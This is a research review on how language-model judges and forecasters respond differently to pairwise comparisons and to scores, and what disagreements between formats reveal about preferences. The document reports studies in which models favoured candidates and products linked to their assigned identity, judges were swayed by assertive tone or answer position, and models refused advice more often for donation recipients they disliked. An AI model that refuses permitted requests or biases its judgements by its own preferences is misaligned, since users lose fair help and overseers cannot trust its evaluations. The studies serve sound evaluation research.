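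The task repeats a forced choice for every word, so even a slight preference could produce a figure close to 100% if it swayed every answer the same way. The answers in a single reply may also influence one another, since a model that has written "GPT" beside the first few good words might continue the pattern.

Lehr and colleagues then used ratings to test whether assigned identity affected practical decisions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised one model and dismissed another. They also rated security software and medical chatbots that ran on different models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they rated the candidate or product linked to their assigned identity significantly higher.

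The differences were small on the seven-point scale. When GPT-4o believed it was ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it believed it was Gemini, the averages were 5.05 and 5.12. But the ratings varied little between runs, so the first difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation and the second just over a quarter. If the ratings in the first comparison were normally distributed, a random rating of the GPT supporter would exceed a random rating of the Gemini supporter about 70% of the time. A gap of less than a fifth of a point can therefore look like a clear preference when the comparison only counts which candidate scored higher.

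The word task measured how strongly a model linked its name to good words, while the ratings measured its opinion of people and products associated with that name, so these results don't show that choices reveal more self-preference than ratings. To compare the formats, researchers would need to have the model both rate two candidates and choose between them, with the same assigned identity each time.

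## Comparisons and scores from language models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, either to rank the models or to select training data. The judge can work pairwise, picking the better of two answers, or pointwise, scoring each answer separately. Researchers can give the judge the same two answers in both formats, which makes judging a useful test of response format. Sometimes they also know which answer is better, for example because only one follows an instruction that a program can check, whereas there is no such check for a person's choice between two gambles or a model's preferences over outcomes.

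The results of these experiments show whether an irrelevant influence, such as a confident tone, affects judges' choices more than their scores. They are not evidence of desirability bias, because the judges had no assigned stake in either answer, and favouring a confident tone is a mistake about quality rather than a preference for an outcome.

### Adding a distracting style

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily style sways a judge, using answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for testing chatbots. Four judges first compared pairs of answers and scored each answer from 1 to 7. Another model then rewrote the answer each judge had favoured less, making it more assertive, more wordy and technical, or more polite and accommodating. The researchers told this model not to change facts or correct errors. They counted a flip if the judge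 then favoured the rewritten answer.

In a second test, each prompt had three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and the judge was supposed to consider only those rules. Both answers followed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons | Correct ties with scores | Correct ties with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
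| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%. The comparison question allowed ties, but the judges rarely chose one.

Scores might flip less often only because they are less sensitive, since a scale too coarse to register a small improvement will also miss a small distraction. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer break one, two or three of the rules and gave it an assertive tone. The two larger judges' comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but their scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores therefore reflected the broken rules and were hardly affected by the tone.

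The MT-Bench flips are harder to interpret because the questions have no checkable answers, and a rewrite meant to change an answer's tone may also make it clearer. Rewriting the same answers in a neutral style would show how many flips come from rewriting in general.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing two answers draws a judge's attention to superficial differences between them. They tested judges on 319 adversarial pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it, and on ordinary MT-Bench pairs that people had already compared. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

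| Judge | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparisons | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Scores were more accurate than comparisons on adversarial pairs and less accurate on ordinary ones, but the scoring method also differed between the two sets. For adversarial pairs, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, which rarely produces a tie. For ordinary pairs, they used the plain score, so the judge could lose accuracy by giving two answers the same number. These ties may explain part of the advantage of comparisons on ordinary pairs.

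When the judges chose the worse answer, their explanations often described its weaknesses accurately. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 such mistakes and found accurate descriptions in 64. Having GPT-3.5 Turbo write about each answer separately before comparing them raised its accuracy on adversarial pairs from 36% to 54%. For GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the gain was less than one percentage point.

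### How a tiny difference becomes a verdict

Suppose a judge would rate summary A at 8.1 and summary B at 8.0 if it could use decimals. It gives both an 8 when it has to use whole numbers, but picks A when asked which is better. If one writer has the same small lead on 100 pairs of summaries, that writer wins all 100 comparisons, even though the two writers' average whole-number scores are identical.

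If the underlying ratings vary randomly between runs, the winner will vary too. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points for each rating, A would win only about 55% of runs.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each compare two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times and score every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of comparison verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same task, and for 28% of tasks the figure was above 20%. The average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini.

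Yagubyan concludes that comparisons amplify differences in quality that don't exist, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is small but unlikely to arise by chance. Yagubyan found no significant difference in scores when testing all the tasks together, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in such a test.

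The verdicts were also steadier than the scores would suggest. If GPT-4.1 mini had chosen winners by scoring each answer once, a gap of 0.36 would have produced the less common verdict about 34% of the time, but the actual figure was 13.9%. The 34% estimate is rough because the gap and the noise differ between tasks, but the difference suggests that comparisons reflect something stable that single scores often miss.

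That could reflect the quality of the answers or a consistent bias. GPT-4o mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan attributes to the answer's position. But GPT-4o mini had also written those answers, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have favoured them for that reason. Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but would not remove either bias.

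The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so verdicts may be more stable in ordinary use. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that unstable verdicts on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. They had models compare 200 school texts for readability, showing each pair in both orders. Gemma 3 4B picked the same text both times in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts were much more stable for texts that teachers had ranked far apart, and those comparisons affect the overall order most. Unstable verdicts matter more when a single comparison decides which answer to use.

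### What tied scores leave out

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides evidence that comparisons can recover real differences. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways, by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the comparisons tied in 3.9%.

In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though separate reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 50% for random picking. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, as one would expect if it was detecting real differences in quality.

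If a tie counts as half right, scores were correct 60.5% of the time and comparisons 80.6%. The sample included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. If GPT-5 judged all of these correctly in both formats, removing them would lower the figures to about 57% and 79%, so they don't explain the gap. A more serious limitation is that the reference scores are only estimates of quality. If a confident tone raised both an answer's reference score and GPT-5's assessment of it, the shared error would have counted as a correct judgment.

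The advantage of comparisons also depended on the task. Comparisons did worse than scores when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 mini had to find the best of four answers and Landesberg accounted for the cost of the extra comparisons.

The scores tied so often because GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible values. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour when three other judges scored 15,406 answers. Depending on the judge, 75% to 99.6% of the scores out of 100 were multiples of five. The scale distinguished answers only about as well as one with 7 to 12 equally used levels. At least two answers tied for the top score on 40% to 47% of prompts, compared with 60% to 66% on a five-point scale and 77% to 78% when the judge could only accept or reject.

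Using the judge's token probabilities can remove some of these ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, scores on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. A conflict meant that the two formats favoured different answers, or that the scores were equal but the judge picked a winner in the comparison. Asking for a score on a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, reduced conflicts to 14.9% of pairs. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from recording the judgement as a single whole number.

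### Preferences that scores conceal

Models that judge recorded speech are similarly sensitive to small differences, but in features that shouldn't always count. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one property of a recording at a time and asked six models to judge its naturalness or overall quality. The five models that could compare recordings all favoured a clip that was 6 decibels louder but otherwise identical. With ties counted as half a win, the louder clip won 57.8% of the time on average. One of the models, SQ-LLM, preferred the louder clips in comparisons but gave both versions identical scores.

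Adding silence to clips produced a larger difference between scores and comparisons in another judge, UniSRM. One second of silence at each end of a clip barely changed the clip's score, but the padded clip won only 6.9% of comparisons against the original.

Huo and colleagues also asked 15 people to compare some of the recordings. The listeners chose the louder clip 61.2% of the time, so the judges' preference for louder clips was not unusual. The judges differed more from the listeners when one clip used a fuller sentence with the same meaning, choosing it 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the listeners. Adding silence to the shorter clip to equalize the durations did not remove the judges' preference, so duration alone can't explain it.

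Comparisons are better than scores for testing whether a judge responds to volume or wording, because an unchanged score may only mean that the scale is too coarse to show the effect. But a developer who used the same comparisons to choose between speech systems could reward the louder one.

### When each format works better

Comparisons work best for choosing between answers that differ in quality but would receive the same score. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges' comparisons agreed with a known reward in a simulated task more often than their scores did. But when the options were nearly equal, every format was close to chance, so replacing tied scores with comparisons will not help much in such cases.

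The judge also needs to see each pair in both orders. When Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare an answer with itself, one judge, Nemotron, returned a tie only 42.3% of the time and otherwise usually picked the first copy. In a tournament that always showed the earlier-listed answer first, Nemotron selected the first of four answers for 67.5% of prompts, compared with about 25% for an unbiased judge. For all three judges, scores out of 100 agreed with the reference more often than the tournament did, but the fixed order probably lowered the tournament's agreement.

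Separate scores are safer than comparisons when the writer of an answer may be trying to impress the judge, or when the task is to check specific rules and two answers can both be fully correct. Unlike comparisons, they can also show that both answers are bad, but only if the judge uses the scale sensibly. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to assess 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The model's ratings and comparisons ordered the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 to the reviewers' scores. But 97% of the ratings fell between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6 failed on the ratings, compared with 66.4% on the comparisons after conversion to the same scale.

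Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. After this adjustment, the ratings agreed with the reviewers slightly more often than the comparisons did and needed about a quarter as many requests to the model. A developer can correct inflated scores this way without switching to comparisons, but only if they know what share of papers should fail.

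## What a disagreement between formats is evidence of

Suppose a language model predicts that Team A will win but, in a separate conversation, puts the team's chance at 45%. This disagreement alone doesn't show that the model has a preference for Team A, because a prediction can be more favourable than a probability for several other reasons.

### From two answers to a preference

The argument needs five premises:

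1. Both answers are about the same event.
2. Both answers rest on the same evidence.
3. The answers are comparable, so anyone who predicts Team A should put its chance above 50%.
4. Whether the respondent wants Team A to win is unrelated to anything else that could affect the forecast.
5. The wording of the question has no other effect that favours Team A.

People may judge a different event in each format because, as Howell and Burnett suggested, they take a prediction to be about this particular game and a probability to be about games like it. A model can make the cruder mistake of giving the probability of the wrong outcome, as DeepSeek V3 seems to have sometimes done in Yongsatianchot and Marsella's study, and this can look like a strong wish.

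People may draw on different evidence because a prediction question prompts them to remember different moments of the game. A model receives the same text both times, but it may write out different reasoning before each answer. Its training data may also include the result of a past game, which may affect its answer in only one of the conversations.

A yes/no answer and a stated probability may not be comparable if a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are not equally bad. A doctor might treat a patient for a disease she considers 20% likely because missing it would be worse than treating it needlessly, not because she hopes the patient is ill. Similarly, a model that has learned to be cautious about medical risks might answer "yes" at a low probability, even when it is asked only for a forecast.

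Researchers can use a coin flip to assign people a team to hope for, but they can't randomly assign a preference that a model already has from training. If they instead write "you want Team A to win" in the prompt, the model may respond as if told to sound like a supporter.

The kind of answer requested can affect responses even when the respondent has no preference about the outcome. Park and colleagues compare their findings with the Wells effect, in which the form of a statistic changes people's verdicts in a legal case but not the probabilities they state. For example, jurors might hear either that a company owns 80% of the buses in a town, or that a witness who is right 80% of the time identified one of the company's buses. They could consider the company equally likely to be responsible in both cases and still return different verdicts. Similarly, a model with no preference between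 two teams might favour Team A in a prediction because it tends to pick the first option or to answer "yes".

Agreement between formats is also only weak evidence that there is no preference. Supporters of the stronger team can give answers that favour it to both questions, and some people forecast against their wishes.

### Guessing what a forecaster wants

People often infer a preference from a single forecast. In *Social Perception of Forecasters* (Stavrova, 2019), 296 Dutch students read about a legal expert who expected a surveillance law either to survive a referendum or to be rejected. On a 1-to-9 scale, they rated his support for the law at 5.76 on average when he expected it to survive and 3.64 when he expected voters to reject it. They also thought he was more right-wing when he expected the law to survive.

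In a second study, 198 online participants judged 28 invented forecasters, each of whom either expected an event or did not. On average, participants rated how much the forecaster wanted the event at 4.92 if the forecaster expected it and 3.99 if not. They inferred more from forecasts about divisive outcomes, such as elections, than from forecasts about outcomes that nearly everyone wants or nearly everyone fears. This is reasonable, since nearly everyone wants a cure for cancer, whether or not they expect one soon.

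Participants also rated how likely and how desirable they found each event. The more closely these two ratings were related for an event, the more participants inferred about someone else's wishes from that person's forecast (a correlation of .80 across the 28 events). So people seem to have some idea of which forecasts tend to be related to people's wishes.

People who infer someone's preferences from his forecast can misjudge him. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Stavrova describes a study about Jack, a loyal supporter of a fictitious political party. Participants doubted his loyalty when he thought his party would probably lose. Stavrova points out that a supporter might say this because he fears jinxing the result, wants to urge others to act, or is trying to be accurate.

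How much a forecast reveals about a wish also depends on the question. In Park and colleagues' basketball game, a coin flip gave each participant an even chance of supporting red. The share of red forecasts that came from red supporters, if the two groups are the same size, is

predictions: 76.3 / (76.3 + 25.9) = 75%

likelihood judgements: 70.5 / (70.5 + 68.9) = 51%.

An observer who heard someone predict a red win could therefore be fairly confident that the person wanted red to win, but would learn almost nothing about that preference from hearing them say that red was more likely to win. Working this out requires knowing how often each side's supporters forecast a red win. Nobody has measured these rates for a language model, so we can't say how much its prediction reveals about any preference it may have.

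### Four explanations of the same disagreement

If a respondent's predictions are more favourable than its probabilities, a wish may be affecting the predictions, but the table lists three other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A wish affects the answer | Reversing which side is desirable reverses the direction of the gap | The gap favours the same side whichever one is desirable |
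| A 50% threshold magnifies noise or a small shift | The gap disappears when percentages are split at 50% | The gap remains between two questions with two answers each |
| The questions have different meanings | Defining both questions precisely removes the gap | Precise definitions make no difference |
| The respondent has no stable attitude | Paraphrasing one question changes answers as much as switching questions | Answers stay the same across paraphrases |

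Noise alone can produce a conflicting pair of answers. Suppose a model's estimate of Team A's chance varies between conversations around an average of 48%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model predicts Team A whenever its estimate is above 50%. It will predict Team A in about 34.5% of conversations and state a percentage below 50% in about 65.5%. If the two conversations are independent, it will predict Team A in one and give Team A less than 50% in the other in 0.345 × 0.655, or about 23%, of pairs. The opposite conflict, predicting Team B while giving Team A more than 50%, will be equally common. A large excess of conflicts in one direction therefore needs another explanation, such as wishful thinking or a difference in noise between the questions.

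People's hopes and a difference in meaning between the questions can also combine to produce a disagreement between formats, as in Park and colleagues' account of hopeful hunches. One could test this by adding an instruction to the prediction question: "Name the side you think has the higher chance, however small the difference." If hopes then affected predictions no more than they affected likelihood judgements, the disagreement would depend on how people had understood the original question. If the instruction also changed the forecasts of people who support neither side, the question's meaning would affect forecasts even when hopes were not involved.

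If a model is merely noisy, its answers vary around the same average whatever the wording, so repeating the question enough times reveals that average. If it has no stable attitude, each new wording can produce a different average. For example, five paraphrases of a prediction question might yield desirability effects of 30, −6, 14, 0 and 22 points. Their average is 12 points, but calling that the model's bias would be misleading. The many models in *Mind the Gap* that answered "Depends" when allowed to may likewise have had no general preference to report.

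### Checking a stated probability against decisions

A disagreement could also arise because the stated probability leaves out relevant information the model has. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this with simplified medical cases. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has, the probability and the decision together should predict who has the condition no better than the probability alone.

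Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 50 of the patients as ill and the other 50 as healthy. If 15 people in each group are ill, the decisions add nothing to the stated probability. If 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second are ill, the model must have used information in its decisions that the 30% left out. (These numbers are invented.)

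Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions changed in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. This second test is necessary because a model whose stated probabilities and decisions were both random would pass the first. Neither test requires knowing how much weight each mistake carries in the model's decisions. They found that the models' decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest models.

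The first test could help identify wishful predictions. If an experimenter randomly chooses which team a model should want to win, the wish is unrelated to the result, so any changes it causes in the predictions can't make them a better guide to who wins. If the predictions help forecast the winner even when the model's percentages are known, they must contain evidence that the percentages omit or reflect imprecisely. A wish could still affect some of the predictions, but it wouldn't fully explain the disagreement.

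The same research group also used stated probabilities to infer how a model weighs different mistakes. In this study, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, let models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. If p is the stated probability of illness, the expected cost of each choice is

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

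rule out: p × cost of a missed case

defer: a fixed cost.

If a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed case 4 and deferral 0.5, the lowest expected penalty comes from ruling out illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnosing it when the probability is above 50%, and deferring in between. The researchers estimated the relative penalties that best explained each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. They also asked each model what penalties it would use. The table shows how often the model's decisions matched those implied by each set of penalties.

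| Model | Costs it reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities predicted their decisions poorly. However, the comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time. A low cost of deferral matches nearly all of those decisions but reveals little about how the model weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

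A model can diagnose illness at a low stated probability without preferring that the patient be ill, because missing an illness can do more harm than a false alarm. A similar difference between the two kinds of error might explain the oil explorers' predictions.

Adding the model's own stated probability to the prompt made it defer less often, which changed the inferred costs. Asking for a percentage and a prediction in the same conversation could therefore change the prediction. Yamin and colleagues also told models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Experimenters who specify costs should therefore check that the inferred costs change as requested.

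### Which answer deserves more weight

The format with the smaller desirability effect does not necessarily give the better forecasts, since a forecaster who always says 50% has no desirability bias but is useless.

Some researchers might accept only a change in likelihood judgements as evidence of wishful thinking, because predictions are fickle and may not reflect what people believe. Park and colleagues see the appeal of this view but argue that predictions are important if people act on them. Five experiments by Stuart and colleagues provide some evidence that people do prepare for the outcomes they want. Participants faced an uncertain event they could not control, such as the end of a basketball game, and tended to prepare as though the outcome they wanted would happen, rather than the one they didn't want.

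Park and colleagues included a similar choice in their basketball experiment, and participants' choices matched their forecasts very closely. But participants chose after forecasting, so some may have acted to match what they had just said. Asking some people to prepare before they make any forecast would show which kind of answer better matches their unprompted behaviour.

Paying people for accuracy is another way to test whether they believe their predictions, but the payment has to be large enough to matter. Simmons and Massey (2012) doubt that people who let their desires guide their predictions will stop doing so to gain a dollar, especially when they care strongly about the result. It is even harder to know what payment would work as an incentive for a language model, but researchers can instead examine whether the model's stated preferences predict its behavior elsewhere.

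In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five unnamed models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients in two ways. They asked each model to choose between every pair of recipients, and to rank 36 of them in a single reply. The two methods gave very similar orders, with correlations of .91 to .92, so these preferences were not just a product of one question format. However, both methods required the model to compare recipients rather than rate them separately.

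The researchers then tested whether the preferences predicted the models' behaviour in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between recipients | Correlations of .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to give advice | All five models refused more often for recipients they liked less |
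| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference |
| Longer tasks using software tools | No significant effect in any model |

Advising someone to donate to one recipient over another is close to saying which one is better, so the high correlations in the first row may partly be due to the similarity of the questions. The reading questions are a stronger test because their correct answers don't depend on the recipient. The effects there were small, and even the most affected model answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. The experiments with longer tasks could have missed an effect this small because they used few tasks and only ten recipients per model.

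Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. Forecasts have correct answers but, like advice, leave room for judgement. Preferences that reliably predict a model's advice may therefore have little effect on its forecasts.

### A test for a language model

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by varying what a model wants and how the question asks for a forecast. It might use 200 close contests that have not yet taken place, so that the model can't recall the results. Each prompt would contain the same evidence about a contest and one version of each of the following:

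- **Desirability:** the model should want one side to win, want the other side to win, or have no preference.
- **Question:** "Which side will win?", "Which side is more likely to win?" or "What is the chance that this side wins?"
- **Order:** either side comes first, and the percentage question asks about either side.

The neutral condition would show whether wanting a side to win raises forecasts for it, wanting its opponent to win lowers them, or both. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, a study of optimism about different social groups, lists its lack of neutral events as a limitation for a similar reason. The neutral prompt should mention both sides, so that removing the wish does not also change which side gets attention.

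Each question would need a fresh conversation, since an earlier answer could affect a later one. With 20 samples of each combination, the experiment would require 3 × 3 × 2 × 20 = 360 replies per contest, or 72,000 in total. Several paraphrases of each question would help detect unstable attitudes, and a version that defines the prediction question precisely would test whether the answers depend on how the question is interpreted.

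If the model gives one side a chance of x% and, in another conversation, gives its opponent y%, the first side's chance can be estimated as

(x + 100 − y) / 2.

Adding 10 points to both answers doesn't change this estimate, so it would cancel out the bias that affected OptimismBench, a tendency to inflate both probabilities. An estimate above 50% would count as a forecast that the side will win.

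The following results are invented. They show how often a model might forecast a win for the side that the evidence puts slightly behind.

| Question | Wants this side | Neutral | Wants the opponent | Desirability effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side will win? | 64% | 40% | 32% | 32 |
| Which side is more likely to win? | 44% | 34% | 30% | 14 |
| What is the chance? (above 50%) | 42% | 34% | 31% | 11 |

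Comparing the two questions that have two answers gives

F = (64 − 32) − (44 − 30) = 18 points.

In the neutral condition, the model also predicts that the side behind will win in 40% of cases but calls that side more likely to win in only 34%. An experimenter who always told the model to support the side behind would measure a gap of 64 − 44 = 20 points and might attribute all of it to the wish, even though 6 points appear without one. A wording effect that adds the same number of points in every condition does not change F. Telling the model to support the side behind raises that side's share of predictions by 24 points, while telling it to support the opponent lowers that share by only 8.

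The uncertainty in F should reflect differences between contests, because repeating the prompt for one contest shows little about how the model would forecast others. If the format difference varies between contests with a standard deviation of 60 points, the standard error for 200 contests is 60 / √200, or about 4.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 26 points. More samples per contest would narrow the interval only to the extent that the variation came from randomness in the replies rather than real differences between contests.

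### Assigned preferences and ones a model already has

Even a clear difference between formats in this experiment might mean only that the model portrays supporters as hopeful in their predictions and realistic in their likelihood judgements. That would be useful to know about how the model plays a role, but it would not show that preferences acquired in training affect its forecasts.

An experimenter can randomly assign which result would satisfy a model's existing preference, even though the preference itself can't be randomly assigned. For example, the experimenter could identify two charities that the model consistently ranks far apart, as Slama and colleagues did with their recipients. The prompt for each contest would say that a sponsor will donate to one charity if the first side wins and to the other if the second side wins, with a coin flip deciding which charity goes with which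 side. The prompt would mention both charities and wouldn't tell the model what to want, so a tendency to forecast wins for the side linked to its preferred charity would be much harder to explain as role-playing.

The model might still ignore the donation, treat the scenario as imaginary, or have preferences about the charities that are too weak to change its forecasts. If the effect on forecasts is as small as the effect on reading accuracy, it will also be hard to detect. If contests vary as much as before, it would take (60 / 0.5)² = 14,400 of them to reduce the standard error to half a point, which would make a 1-point format difference just detectable.
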